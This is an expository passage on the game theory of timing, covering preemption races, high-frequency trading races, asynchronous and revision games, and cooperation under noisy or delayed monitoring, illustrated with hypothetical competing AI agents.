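In the version with rounds, the 60-second game had 16 possible entry dates, four seconds apart, and subjects could not see an entry until the next date. Other versions ran in continuous time without a freeze and lasted 10, 60 or 280 seconds, so a player's reaction time took up a large, moderate or very small share of the game. The subjects were 274 students at the University of British Columbia, who each played 30 games against randomly chosen opponents.

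The table shows median entry times, adjusted because once one player enters, the other's intended entry time can't be observed. The last column shows what each player would earn if both entered at the median time.

| Version | Lag, % of game | Median entry, % of game | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounds, 60 seconds | 6.7 | 0 | 20.0 |
| Continuous, 10 seconds | 5.0 | 2.2 | 21.7 |
| Continuous, 60 seconds | 0.8 | 18.8 | 31.5 |
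| Continuous, 280 seconds | 0.2 | 32.5 | 35.4 |
| Continuous with freeze, 60 seconds | 0 | 39.2 | 36.0 |

The frozen-clock results most strongly support Simon and Stinchcombe. Any entry time from 0 to 40 percent of the game was consistent with theory, and nearly everyone chose a time close to 40. Subjects also seem to have understood the game, because in both the rounds and frozen-clock versions, more than 95 percent of second entrants entered at the first opportunity.

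Exact equilibrium predicts immediate entry in all three versions with a natural lag, but subjects entered almost immediately only in the 10-second game. This is probably because the reward for entering first shrinks as the lag becomes a smaller share of the game. Entering half a second before a rival gains about 20 points in the 10-second game, 3.3 in the 60-second game and 0.7 in the 280-second game. Waiting until t* rather than entering at the start is worth up to 16 points in all three. The sizes of these gains don't affect the exact equilibrium because it assumes that each player knows precisely what the other will do.

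A player who doesn't know this has to weigh the two risks. Suppose A thinks B is equally likely to enter now or to wait until t*. A should enter immediately in the 10-second game, after 19.8 percent of the 60-second game and after 30.8 percent of the 280-second game. These times are close to the observed medians.

### Minimizing regret

Calford and Oprea also consider minimax regret, a rule for choosing a plan without using probabilities. A player's regret is the difference between what it earned and what it could have earned had it known the other player's plan. The player chooses the plan whose largest possible regret is smallest.

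In the 60-second game, suppose A plans to enter at second 12. If B would have waited until second 24, A earns about 3.7 points less than it would have by entering at second 23.5, just before B. If B instead enters half a second before A, A again earns about 3.7 points less than it could have by preempting B. If A plans to enter at the start, its regret could be 15 points, because B might have waited. If A plans to enter later than second 12, its regret could be slightly more than 3.7 points, because B might enter just before it. The rule therefore picks a time close to second 12, which is 20 percent of the way through the game. It picks 31 percent for the 280-second game and 40 percent when there is no lag.

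This fits the data better than the alternatives Calford and Oprea tried. A player who assumes the other is equally likely to enter at any possible time would also wait longer as the lag shrinks, but the predicted times are less accurate. A player who maximizes its worst possible payoff would enter immediately with any lag, as exact equilibrium predicts.

Two things weaken the case for minimax regret. Calford and Oprea chose the rule after they had seen the main results, and with these payoffs the time it selects has only a slightly lower maximum regret than some other times. In the 60-second game, planning to wait until second 24 has a maximum regret of 3.9 points, compared with 3.7 for the selected time. Subjects are unlikely to have noticed such a small difference. They may have been weighing the same two risks in some rougher way. For example, assuming a 50% chance that the other player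 enters now leads to almost identical predictions.

Minimax regret passed further tests. In additional sessions, Calford and Oprea cut Π_F from 4 to 1.4. This reduces the gain from entering one date before second 24 from 26 points to 3.7. Exact equilibrium still predicts immediate entry in rounds, but subjects now waited for about 20 percent of the game, as minimax regret predicts. With the frozen clock, they still entered about 40 percent of the way through, also as predicted. The rule works for Friedman and Oprea's prisoner's dilemma too. Under the rule, cooperation can break down no earlier than second 56.5 with the Mix-b payoffs and 55.5 with the Hard payoffs, and the median pair stopped cooperating about two seconds later in both cases.

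Subjects did not move towards exact equilibrium in the longer games, even after thirty games of experience. A player who enters at second 12 never learns whether the other would have entered at second 13 or waited until second 24, so much of the uncertainty remains after repeated play.

### When the first mover takes everything

In Calford and Oprea's game, a player who follows quickly loses very little. *Preemption Games* (Anderson, Friedman and Oprea, 2008) studies the opposite case, in which only the first to invest earns anything. The opportunity's value changes at random but tends to rise, and the opportunity may disappear at any moment. Each investor has a private cost, and the winner earns the value at the moment of investing minus their own cost.

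An investor without rivals should wait until the value is well above its cost. With a cost of 60, it should wait for a value of about 90 or 108 in the two versions that Anderson and colleagues used. With two rivals whose costs are equally likely to lie anywhere between 50 and 80, the same investor should act at just under 67, because waiting for a higher value mostly gives a rival the chance to invest first. The calculation resembles bidding in an auction, where asking for a larger profit lowers the chance of winning.

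Anderson and colleagues tested this with 72 students. Investors without rivals acted at a median value of about 80 in one version and 87 in the other, while those with two rivals acted at 66 or 67 in both. Competition therefore removed most of the benefit of waiting, along with the effect of conditions that made waiting more valuable. It did select efficient investors, since the one with the lowest cost won about 80 percent of the time and the one with the highest cost won less than 5 percent. Over 25 rounds of competition, subjects accepted smaller and smaller margins.

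Reaction speed did not matter in this experiment, because subjects did not find out who had invested until the round was over. Finding out sooner would not have helped them, because nothing was left to take once someone had invested.

Players may also discover an opportunity at different times, without knowing who found it first. *Clock games* (Brunnermeier and Morgan, 2010) models this by starting each player's clock when that player receives a private signal. Players wait less when their clocks start closer together. If players can see one another's moves, the rest move immediately after the first. The paper's experiments broadly support both predictions.

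### Races between trading programs

In some financial market races, waiting has no value. When a share's price changes on one exchange, offers at the old price may remain on another for a moment. Trading programs rush to accept these outdated offers, while the programs that posted them rush to cancel. Ordinary market data record only the winner because orders that arrive too late have no effect.

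Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, obtained the missing records from the London Stock Exchange. They examined every message that traders sent about the shares of 350 large companies over nine weeks in 2015, including failed attempts to trade or cancel. The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner most often beat the next program by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. In about 4 percent of races, the winner's message arrived slightly later than the loser's, but the exchange's computers processed it first.

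An average race was worth only about £2, but races made up 22 percent of trading volume in FTSE 100 shares. Six firms won 82 percent of them. The other firms posted 58 percent of the offers taken in races but took only 20 percent, so on balance the fastest firms profited at the others' expense. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that races are worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

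Such a race continues however fast the programs react. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so one program would come first even if all of them received the news at the same instant and used the same equipment. A small lead is worth the same whether the programs react in milliseconds or microseconds, so firms keep paying for speed. Firms that post offers then charge other investors more to cover the risk of failing to cancel an offer in time.

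Aquilina and colleagues estimate that a market design that eliminates these races would cut the cost of trading by 17 percent. The remedy they discuss is trading in rounds. In frequent batch auctions, an exchange collects the orders that arrive during a short interval and processes them together, so a lead of a few microseconds rarely matters. Rounds had the opposite effect in Calford and Oprea's entry game, where they gave an early entrant four seconds alone in the market and players lost the benefit of waiting. Traders in these races have nothing to gain by waiting, and rounds remove the reward for arriving a moment sooner.

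### Which tasks put AI agents in a race

A race to move first requires a move that is costly or impossible to undo and an advantage in making it first. The two database agents are not in such a race, since each can change its query rate again and punish the other later. The same is true of agents that can change a posted price or cancel a reservation free of charge.

Suppose two shops each have an agent that decides when to start a winter sale, and neither agent can call off its sale once it starts. A longer sale costs both shops money, but the first to start attracts the other's customers. Each agent can start its sale as soon as it notices the other's, so this resembles the entry game, and quick replies make it safer to wait. Quick replies don't have this effect on a product launch if the second company would rather wait for costs to fall, because seeing the first launch sooner doesn't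 change its best reply.

Agents that compete for the last appointment at a clinic, or for a bounty that goes to the first person to report a software flaw, are in a winner-takes-all race. Competition leads them to submit the flaw report too early if more work would improve it. An appointment request can't be improved, so only speed matters. The booking system's operator can remove the advantage of being fast by collecting requests for a minute and then drawing lots.

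Some irreversible moves give the advantage to the agent that goes second. Smirnov and Wait give the example of phone makers, where a later entrant may be able to sell a better phone at a lower cost. Similarly, if two research agents need the result of an expensive test, and whichever agent runs it must pay while the other can read the result for free, each has a reason to wait for the other, and the test may come too late.

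Calford and Oprea expect automated agents to reduce lags and so bring many interactions closer to perfectly continuous time. This is plausible for simple programs, but an agent that consults a language model before every move can be much slower than a person pressing a key. With the lag of about 20 seconds estimated above for an agent running on GPT-6 Astra, players of the entry game who follow minimax regret would enter within the first 20 seconds of a ten-minute game. In a one-hour game, they would enter after about 14 minutes, although both would do best to wait 24 minutes. An agent that computes exact best replies, and expects its rival to do the same, would enter immediately in either game.

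Unequal lags make the faster agent more likely to start the race. If A reacts in one second and B in 20, A can gain 2.2 points in the one-hour game by entering before B can respond, while B can gain only 0.1 in the same way. B can make waiting safer for both by preparing its reply in advance.

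## Agents that move at different times

Two agents can be equally fast and still never act at the same moment. Suppose A and B each reconsider their action every ten seconds, A at seconds 0, 10 and 20 and B at seconds 5, 15 and 25. Each choice still stands for ten seconds, as it would if they chose at the same time, but each agent chooses while the other's action is fixed and visible. How much this changes the outcome depends mainly on whether the agents have the same goal.

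### When both want the same outcome

Suppose A and B exchange files and need to use the same format. Each earns 2 points a second if both use the new format, 1 if both use the old one, and nothing if their formats differ. *An "Anti-Folk Theorem" for a Class of Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 1995) analyses a game with these payoffs. Economists call it a game of pure coordination because both players always receive the same payoff.

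If the agents choose simultaneously, they can stay with the old format forever, because neither gains by switching alone. A could switch as a signal, but B may expect A to switch back in the next round, and A will do so if it expects B to keep the old format. Any average payoff from 2/3 to 2 is possible in equilibrium. The agents earn the lowest, 2/3, if each picks the new format at random with probability one third.

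Now suppose A and B take turns, starting with both on the old format. A switches at second 10 and can't change again until second 20, so when B moves at second 15, it will earn nothing for the next five seconds unless it switches too. If B switches, both earn 2 points a second from then on. A gives up 5 points while it waits for B and has earned them back by second 20. If the relationship could end at any moment, switching is worthwhile for A as long as the relationship lasts at least 7.2 more seconds on average.

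This assumes that both agents will keep the new format once they have it. Lagunoff and Matsui (1996), in *Asynchronous Choice in Repeated Coordination Games*, prove that they will. Let v be the lowest average payoff that any equilibrium could give the agents when both are using the new format. The agent whose turn it is can simply keep that format. It then earns 2 until the next turn, when it can still expect at least v. If δ is the weight on everything from the next turn onwards, then

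v ≥ (1 − δ) × 2 + δv,

which simplifies to v ≥ 2. Since 2 is also the most they can earn, they never leave. The argument needs equal payoffs because the other agent moves next, and it looks after A's payoff only because its own is the same.

Threats can't change this. Suppose B threatens to return to the old format for a while unless A returns to it now. Carrying out the threat would harm B as much as A, so B would do it only to avoid an even longer spell with the old format. An agent would impose that longer spell only under another threat, and so on. Each extension adds less to the average loss than the one before, while the benefit of staying with the new format for another turn does not shrink. At some point in the series, an agent would rather stay with the new format than carry out its threat, so the threats that depend on it fail too.

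The result holds for any number of sufficiently patient players, even if their turns come at random times, as long as no two can revise at once. The gap between turns can be tiny. In one of Lagunoff and Matsui's examples, both players revise about once per unit of time, almost together and in random order. But the second player has to see the first one's move before its own turn, because an agent that learns of the move only afterward is in effect still choosing simultaneously.

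Equal payoffs are a strong requirement. In another of their examples, both players like the same outcome best, but being left there alone is very costly:

| | B uses new | B uses old |
|---|---|---|
| **A uses new** | 100, 100 | −200, 50 |
| **A uses old** | 50, −200 | 10, 10 |

Here patient players can get stuck earning 10 each. If A expects B to abandon the new format at its next turn, A would rather leave first and earn 50 for a while than stay and earn −200. B reasons the same way, so if each expects the other to leave, both do. Once both use the old format, neither wants to return to the new one alone.

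Very impatient players can also get stuck, since they won't accept a temporary loss to reach a better outcome. Between these extremes, Lagunoff and Matsui find a range of patience in which the best outcome is the only equilibrium. Such a range exists if the second-highest payoff is less than 40 percent of the way from the lowest to the highest. In the table it is 83 percent. Patience here means how much a player values what happens after the next turn, so agents that revise more often count as more patient. Revising faster could therefore bring the bad equilibrium back.

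### Why turns don't solve the prisoner's dilemma

In the file format game, B's best reply to A's switch also helps A. But if the two database agents are both flooding the server and A stops, B, like Hume's second farmer, will stop too only if it expects something in return later. If neither agent expects that, both will keep flooding the server, whichever moves first.

*A Folk Theorem for Asynchronously Repeated Games* (Yoon, 2001) shows that the folk theorem still holds when players take turns, under two conditions. No player's payoffs may be a rescaled version of another's, and every player must get a turn within some limited number of periods, or at least within a finite number on average. The prisoner's dilemma meets the first condition because A's best outcome is B's worst. Patient players who move at different times can therefore still cooperate, but it isn't certain that they will.

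Punishment is harder to organise when players take turns. A player that has deviated may get the chance to deviate again before anyone else has moved. Yoon's strategies deal with this by making the punishment longer each time. Yoon left open whether punishments of a fixed length would be enough.

A later paper, *The effective minimax value of asynchronously repeated games* (Yoon, 2003), explains both results in terms of how low a player's payoff can be pushed if anyone who shares its interests will help. Suppose two players always earn the same payoff, and the four possible outcomes pay 3, 2, 1 and 0. From the worst outcome, one player can raise the payoff to 2 by changing its action, and the other can then raise it to 3. When they move simultaneously, only one of these changes counts, so the guaranteed payoff is 2. When they alternate, both changes count, so the guaranteed payoff is 3. In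 the prisoner's dilemma, no other player shares A's interests, so nobody else will make a second change to raise A's payoff.

The order of moves does affect how long a defector gains before the other can respond. Suppose both database agents play grim trigger, see each other's actions immediately, and revise every ten seconds on average. The earlier formula for the longest lag that cooperation can bear then gives these results:

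| Timing of moves | Longest wait for a response | Shortest average relationship in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|---|
| Both together | 10 seconds | 14.4 seconds |
| B five seconds after A | 5 seconds | 7.2 seconds |
| B one second after A | 9 seconds | 13.0 seconds |
| Each at random times | No limit, 10 seconds on average | 10.0 seconds |

The agents revise equally often in every row, so the differences come only from the order of moves. Even spacing works best because neither agent has to wait much longer than the other to punish a defection. If B moves one second after A, B can punish A after one second, but A needs nine seconds to punish B.

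### Revising a choice before a deadline

Sometimes agents can change their minds many times, but only their final choices count. For example, traders can revise their orders until a stock exchange opens. *Revision Games* (Kamada and Kandori, 2020) studies such situations. Each player first prepares an action, which the others can see. Chances to revise it then arrive at random until a deadline, when the most recently prepared actions take effect and the players receive their only payoff. The random timing matters in the basic model, but the moves are not asynchronous because both players revise at the same moments.

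This does not produce cooperation in the two-action prisoner's dilemma. Suppose the database agents must fix their query rates at midnight, and a chance to revise comes about once a minute. They plan to stay at the moderate rate until one minute before midnight and to choose flooding at any chance after that. With 61 seconds left, an agent that gets a chance risks little by switching early, because the next chance will almost certainly come in the final minute, when both will choose flooding anyway. So the agents should plan to switch earlier, and the same argument applies to each earlier time until no period of cooperation is left.

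*Essays in Revision Games* (Kamada, 2012) explains that the chance of a future reward falls to zero as the deadline approaches, so cooperation requires the gain from defecting to fall to zero as well, and fast enough. This is possible when players can choose how much to cooperate.

*Cooperation in Revision Games and Some Applications* (Kamada and Kandori, 2019) gives an example in which two players exchange goods. Giving an amount a is worth a to the other player and, in the simplest version, lowers the giver's own payoff by a². Together they do best when each gives ½, which leaves each with a payoff of ¼. If a chance to revise comes once a minute on average, the best grim-trigger plan is to offer ½ until one minute before the deadline and then reduce the offer in proportion to the time left. A player who gets a chance with 30 seconds left offers ¼, and one with six seconds left offers 0.05.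 If either player offers less than the plan requires, both offer nothing from then on.

With six seconds left, withdrawing the offer saves 0.0025 points, while the other player's offer is worth 0.05. The saving shrinks much faster than the benefit, so even a small risk of losing the benefit deters a player from withdrawing. On average the players earn 74 percent of what full cooperation would give them. This figure doesn't depend on how often chances to move arrive, as long as the game lasts longer than the average wait for one. If both the cost and the benefit are proportional to the amount offered, the saving and the benefit shrink at the same rate, and no cooperation is possible.

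The same reasoning applies to firms that can revise their prices until their shops open. If their products are identical, either firm can take all the customers by charging slightly less, so the temptation stays large and collusion fails. It works when customers have a reason to prefer one firm. Kamada and Kandori place two firms at opposite ends of a street and measure the difference between them by the cost to a customer of travelling its whole length, as a share of what the product is worth to the customer:

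| Travel cost, share of product's value | Profit, share of full collusion |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 0.1 | 43% |
| 0.2 | 64% |
| 0.3 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 96% |

In an indefinitely repeated game, by contrast, sufficiently patient firms can collude even if their products are identical. When firms choose quantities instead of prices, Kamada finds that revisions can let them earn more than 96 percent of the collusive profit.

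Cooperation in the two-action prisoner's dilemma becomes possible again if nobody knows when the deadline will come. Kamada and Kandori imagine two samurai guarding a village that bandits will attack once, on an unknown night. Every night each samurai either defends the gate or hides, and each can see what the other does. When the attack comes, they get 2 each if both defend and nothing if both hide. If only one defends, he gets −1 and the other gets 3. If the samurai don't discount the future, defending is worth 2 to each. Hiding is worth 3 times the chance of an attack that night, because if none comes, both will hide from then on and get nothing. They can therefore cooperate if that chance is no more than two thirds. Although the attack comes only once, the situation is mathematically the same as a repeated game.

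Kamada analyses revision games in which players get to move at different times, in work later published as Calcagno, Kamada and colleagues (2014). If one outcome is best for both players, it is the only equilibrium outcome. This holds even in the game with a payoff of −200, where patient players could get stuck when they earned payoffs continuously. Near a deadline, nobody has a reason to leave an outcome worth 100, because the last player to move has no retaliation to fear. By backward induction, nobody leaves it earlier either. If both have prepared the old format, A gains by switching as long as B has at least a 70 percent chance of getting to respond. If B gets to move once a minute on average, A needs at least 72 seconds left.

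Two players may also prefer different ways of coordinating, for example when each wants both players to use its own format. The revision game then nearly always has a single equilibrium outcome, which depends on the payoffs and on how often each player can revise.

### One mistake between tit-for-tat players

So far the players have carried out their plans perfectly. When agents make mistakes, the order of moves matters even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A and B both play tit for tat, which copies the other's last move, and A defects by accident in round 2. C stands for cooperation and D for defection, and A moves first when they take turns:

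| Round | A, together | B, together | A, in turn | B, in turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | C | C | C |
| 2 | D (mistake) | C | D (mistake) | D |
| 3 | C | D | D | D |
| 4 | D | C | D | D |
| 5 | C | D | D | D |

When the agents choose at the same time, the mistake sets off the alternating exploitation described earlier, and each earns an average of 2.5 points per round under the usual payoffs. When they take turns, B has already seen the mistake and defects in round 2. A copies the defection, and both defect from then on, earning 1 point each per round.

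An accidental defection therefore does more damage when the agents take turns, but a single accidental cooperation repairs it completely. If A cooperates by accident in round 5, B copies it and cooperation returns. If both agents make the two kinds of mistake equally often, they cooperate half the time in the long run, whether they take turns or move at the same time.

Win-stay, lose-shift, another well-known strategy, depends much more on simultaneous moves. It repeats its last action if the other player cooperated and changes it otherwise. When two such players move simultaneously, a mistaken defection leads to one round of mutual defection, and then both return to cooperation. When they take turns, the same mistake starts an endless cycle of two defections followed by one cooperative move. Firm-but-fair players do recover when they take turns, because each defects only if it cooperated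 last time and the other player then defected. After one player defects by mistake, the other defects once, the first cooperates, and the other then cooperates too.

### Which strategies survive

*Cooperation in alternating interactions with memory constraints* (Park, Nowak and Hilbe, 2022) works out which strategies can sustain cooperation when players alternate. A player either gives the other a benefit b at a cost c to itself, or does nothing. The paper considers strategies that depend only on each player's last move, and calls a strategy a partner if it cooperates fully with itself and is a best reply to itself.

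If players make no mistakes, the same strategies are partners whether the players move simultaneously or take turns. Tit for tat is a partner, and so are win-stay, lose-shift and firm-but-fair if b is at least twice c. Partners are easier to identify when players take turns, because a player facing one of these strategies can do as well as possible by remembering only the other's last move. It is then enough to check four replies: always cooperate, always defect, copy the other player, or do the opposite.

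When players make mistakes, a partner in the alternating game must sometimes choose its move at random. Firm-but-fair, for example, always cooperates at its next turn after both players have defected. If B plays firm-but-fair and A has the first turn after mutual defection, A can defect again, save the cost of cooperating, and still have B cooperate. Park and colleagues find that a partner must cooperate after mutual defection sometimes but not always. If b is 3, c is 1 and players err in 2 percent of moves, a randomised version of firm-but-fair must do so about 65 percent of the time. A's cooperation then raises B's chance of cooperating from about 65 to nearly 100 percent, which is worth about one point to A, the same as the cost of cooperating.

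The other extreme is generous tit for tat, which forgives any defection about 65 percent of the time. All the partners lie on a line between these two strategies. None is evolutionarily stable, meaning able to drive out every rare alternative. Players who always cooperate do just as well in a population of partners, so they can spread by chance and leave the population open to defectors. Win-stay, lose-shift is stable when moves are simultaneous, mistakes are rare, and b is more than twice c.

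Park and colleagues also simulated populations of 100 players who tended to copy those with higher payoffs. Without mistakes, cooperation was about equally common whether players moved simultaneously or alternated. With a 2 percent error rate, it was less common when players alternated, especially at intermediate benefits. Cooperation fell further when turns came irregularly, so that one player could move twice in a row. But the difference between alternating and simultaneous games was smaller than the lack of a stable strategy would suggest. No strategy lasts forever in a finite population, so the level of cooperation also depends on how quickly it returns after a collapse.

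Players can also change their strategies at different times, as distinct from acting at different times. This kind of asynchrony wiped out cooperation in Huberman and Glance's spatial simulation, in which players copy their neighbours. Martin Nowak, Sebastian Bonhoeffer and Robert May replied in 1994 with simulations in which cooperators and defectors coexisted whether players updated simultaneously or at different times. This held for a range of payoffs and also when copying was partly random. Huberman and Glance's result therefore doesn't show that cooperation in space generally requires everyone to update at once.

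In *Direct reciprocity in asynchronous interactions* (Sun, Su and Wang, 2025), two players take turns, and their moves change the condition of a shared resource. A player who cooperates loses 1 point and gives the other player 2 points when the resource is in good condition, or 1.5 when it is in poor condition. Two cooperative moves in a row put the resource in good condition, and any defection puts it in poor condition. Cooperating after a defection restores it half the time.

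In simulated populations of 50 players who made no mistakes, the cooperation rate was 48 percent when the resource could change condition, 28 percent when it was always good and 13 percent when it was always poor. The changeable resource produced more cooperation than the permanently good one because a defector reduces the value of the next favour it receives. If the benefits of a favour in the good and poor conditions differ by at least the cost of cooperating, a player gains nothing by defecting, even against someone who never retaliates. Any strategy that continues to cooperate after mutual cooperation is then a partner.

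Sun and colleagues found that players cooperated less when they took turns than when they moved simultaneously, under most of the rules they tried for how the resource changes. They attribute this partly to uncertainty and mistrust, but their simulated players only copy successful strategies and form no expectations. Another of their explanations fits the model better, which is that the resource can change between moves when players take turns, so a defector can leave more of the damage to the other player. The main exception was a rule under which the latest defection always damages the resource and later cooperation has at most a moderate chance of restoring it. Under that rule, defecting always reduces the defector's next benefit, even before the other player has retaliated.

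## Late or noisy observation of what others do

In the games so far, each agent found out exactly what the other had done, even if late. The agents at the database don't, because the server may slow down for reasons other than defection. If they react faster, a defector still has less time to gain, but they judge each other on less evidence.

*Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Abreu, Milgrom and Pearce, 1991) distinguishes the effects of three changes: making agents more patient, shortening the period for which their actions stay fixed, and shortening their wait for information. With perfect observation, all three have the same effect. With noisy observation, more patience still helps cooperation, but the other two changes can harm it. The amount of harm depends on whether the agents are watching for signs of defection or of cooperation.

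### When defection makes bad events more frequent

Suppose the agents learn their scores only when the relationship ends. Until then, the only sign of flooding is a time-out, which the server reports to both agents at once. Time-outs occur once a minute on average if both agents cooperate and three times a minute if one of them floods the server.

If both agents always cooperate, every time-out is a false alarm. They still have to respond to time-outs, because otherwise either could flood the server without consequences. Let λ be the rate of time-outs under mutual cooperation and ℓ the factor by which a defection multiplies that rate (3 here). After each time-out, both agents switch to permanent defection with probability α. They have to make the same choice, so they might base it on the last digits of the time-out's timestamp.

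Let v be the average payoff per second that each agent expects while they are cooperating. A switch to permanent defection costs each of them (v − P)/r, where r is again the chance per second that the relationship ends. False alarms cause such switches at the rate αλ, so

v = R − αλ(v − P)/r.

An agent that floods the server gains T − R per second, but raises the rate of punishment by α(ℓ − 1)λ. Flooding doesn't pay if

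α(ℓ − 1)λ(v − P)/r ≥ T − R.

Punishing more often than necessary only wastes payoff, so the agents do best with the smallest α that satisfies this condition. The two sides are then equal, which makes the loss from false alarms (T − R)/(ℓ − 1). The best symmetric payoff is therefore

v = R − (T − R)/(ℓ − 1).

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and ℓ = 3, each agent earns 2 points a second, halfway between the 1 point from mutual defection and the 3 from full cooperation. With ℓ = 5, it would earn 2.5. With ℓ = 2, meaning a defection only doubles the rate of time-outs, the formula gives 1 point, which the agents could get by always defecting.

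Since α is a probability, it can't exceed 1, and this determines how patient the agents must be:

r ≤ λ[(ℓ − 1)(R − P) − (T − R)]/(T − R).

In the example, this reduces to r ≤ λ, so the relationship must last, on average, at least as long as the time between false alarms, which is one minute. Patience beyond this point does not raise the payoff. More patient agents lose more from each punishment, so they can punish less often, and the two effects cancel out.

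Punishment can be temporary. In a relationship that lasts an hour on average, both agents could respond to each time-out by flooding the server for about a minute and then return to the moderate rate. They would spend about half their time cooperating, for an average of 2 points. Each punishment lowers each agent's total by about 60 points. A defector causes two extra time-outs a minute, so for every minute it defects, it loses 120 points to punishment, the same amount it gains by flooding the server.

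The agents could do better if they had to hold each action for a full minute, because they could then punish only after three or more time-outs in the same minute. This happens in 8 percent of minutes if both cooperate and 58 percent if one defects, so it is about seven times as likely when one defects. A single time-out in any instant is only three times as likely. With one-second intervals, two time-outs almost never fall in the same interval, so the agents have to punish on the basis of one. With one-minute actions, each agent could earn 2.68 points a second, as long as the relationship lasted about three minutes on average.

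### When defection makes good events rarer

Now suppose the server reports each completed maintenance job instead of time-outs. It can complete these jobs only when traffic is low, so it averages three a minute if both agents cooperate and one a minute if either floods it. The only sign of a defection is that no job has been completed for a while.

In any one second, the chance of no completed job is 95 percent if both cooperate and 98 percent if one defects. An agent that punished every such second would punish a cooperator almost as often as a defector. Longer intervals provide better evidence:

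| Actions fixed for | No job, both cooperate | No job, one defects | Best payoff per second | Average relationship needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 95% | 98% | 1 | – |
| 15 seconds | 47% | 78% | 1 | – |
| 30 seconds | 22% | 61% | 1.84 | 3.4 minutes |
| 1 minute | 5% | 37% | 2.69 | 4.2 minutes |
| 2 minutes | 0.2% | 14% | 2.96 | 16 minutes |

When the interval is shorter than about 21 seconds, the agents can do no better than mutual defection, however patient they are. Pearce and colleagues show more generally that as the interval shrinks, symmetric cooperation collapses in the good-news case, but some of it can survive in the bad-news case.

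Fast agents can agree to judge each other once a minute, but this works only if neither knows during the minute how the test is going. If the server completes a job ten seconds in, both agents know at once that they have passed, so both can flood the server for the remaining 50 seconds.

The server could solve this by announcing completed jobs in batches. Suppose it reports once a minute and the agents punish only if the report is empty. An agent that floods the server for one second gains 2 points and raises the chance of an empty report by about a thirtieth. To offset that gain, the expected loss from punishment must be 60 points per report, because flooding raises that loss by a thirtieth, or 2 points. The expected loss is the same for any batch length, so longer batches leave the agent with more points per second. An agent that could earn 180 points in a one-minute batch keeps 120, or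 2 a second, while in a two-minute batch it keeps 300 of 360, or 2.5 a second.

Longer batches require more patience. If both agents cooperate, an empty report is so rare in a long batch that the agents must threaten an enormous loss after one to deter cheating. The relationship would have to last an average of about 20 minutes with one-minute batches, four and a half hours with two-minute batches, and ten million years with ten-minute batches. *Cooperative Institutions* (Evdokimov and Rahman, 2014) finds the same problem in a game with a signal every 0.15 seconds. If players punish only when all 20 signals in a three-second batch are bad, the game must last more than a thousand years on average.

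The proposed remedy is to be less lenient, for example by punishing if more than half the signals in a long batch are bad. The database agents could punish if a ten-minute report showed 20 jobs or fewer instead of the expected 30. They would then earn about 2.7 points a second if their relationship lasted an hour on average.

### When nobody can tell who defected

Time-outs and completed jobs are discrete events, but many signs of defection change gradually, such as a market price or a server's average response time. *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production* (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007) studies two firms that sell an identical product and secretly choose how much to produce. Each wants both firms to restrict output and keep the price high, but each gains by producing a little more itself. They see only the market price, which depends on their total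 output and random noise.

Sannikov and Skrzypacz prove that collusion between firms becomes impossible as the interval between decisions shrinks to zero. The firms can then earn no more than they would if they ignored the future. The result holds if noisy information arrives continuously with no sudden events, firms can respond to it quickly, and it reveals only their total output.

Suppose the firms start a price war whenever the average price over an interval falls below some cutoff. If the interval becomes a hundred times shorter, a firm gains only a hundredth as much by overproducing during it, so the extra risk of a price war can also be a hundredth as large. But the average price is ten times noisier. The chance of starting a price war by mistake in any one interval falls only about tenfold, while there are a hundred times as many intervals. False alarms therefore become about ten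 times as frequent, and as the interval shrinks further, they wipe out the gains from collusion.

In one example, perfect collusion would earn each firm 12.5 percent more than ordinary competition. If the firms can change their output 100 times a year, they can gain at most about 1.5 percent. Very long intervals between changes also hurt collusion, as they do under perfect observation, so an intermediate interval is best.

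The result is surprising because the firms may have no doubt about whether they are colluding overall. In another of Sannikov and Skrzypacz's examples, anyone could easily tell from the price. But the firms can't detect a brief increase in output, so a firm can keep making such increases without being caught.

Price wars harm both firms. Making the firm that overproduced compensate the other would be cheaper, but the price doesn't reveal which firm that was. Suppose the firms take turns being the only producer, and the active firm gets a longer turn if the price falls suspiciously low. This deters the idle firm from producing, but it encourages the active firm to overproduce and extend its own turn. Payments between the firms fail for the same reason. Reviewing the price less often doesn't help either if the firms can still watch it between reviews. A firm that overproduces early in the review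 period keeps all the extra profit, while both firms share the cost of bringing the price back up before the review.

The conclusion depends on the order of limits, as it did for fine grids. Sufficiently patient firms can come close to perfect collusion at any fixed interval, because they can reserve a very harsh punishment for extremely low prices, but if patience is held fixed, a short enough interval eliminates collusion. The proof covers only strategies that respond to public information. Sannikov and Skrzypacz expect the result to extend to strategies that also depend on a firm's own past private actions, but they do not prove this.

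Firms can escape the result by changing one of its conditions. A cartel that produced lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, first tried to maintain a target price and failed. One member was overproducing, and the others could not prove it from the price. The cartel then had a trade association collect each company's sales figures once a month, which identified any company that had sold too much. That company had to buy lysine from those that had sold too little.

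An independent survey at fixed intervals or a delay in the price data can also make some collusion possible. Selling different products at separate prices helps too, provided the prices show clearly enough which firm deviated. Two firms that can pay each other can collude perfectly in the special case where neither can produce more than a monopolist would. They take turns producing at full capacity, so the active firm cannot overproduce to gain a larger payment.

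Firms would also like to commit to reacting slowly. If each could see how often the other can change its output, they would choose a moderate interval between changes. If they choose in secret, each prefers to be as fast as possible so it can respond to every price movement, and collusion fails. The same applies to how often they check the price.

### Signals that reach agents at different times

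So far, both agents have received each signal at the same moment. In practice, one may check the server a few seconds before the other. Fudenberg and Olszewski (2011) study this problem in *Repeated games with asynchronous monitoring of an imperfect signal*. In their example, a firm that is tempted to cut quality sells to a series of customers, each of whom cares only about the current purchase. Both sides check a record of the firm's performance at random times, and neither knows when the other last looked.

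If the record consists of separate bad events, such as product failures, the different checking times hardly matter once both sides check often. The best payoff approaches the value given by the earlier formula, full cooperation minus (T − R)/(ℓ − 1), with T − R replaced by the firm's gain from cutting quality. Customers only need to delay their response slightly. If each side checks every ten seconds on average, a customer who sees a failure keeps buying until about seven seconds after it happened, because until then the firm has probably not seen it and is still providing good quality.

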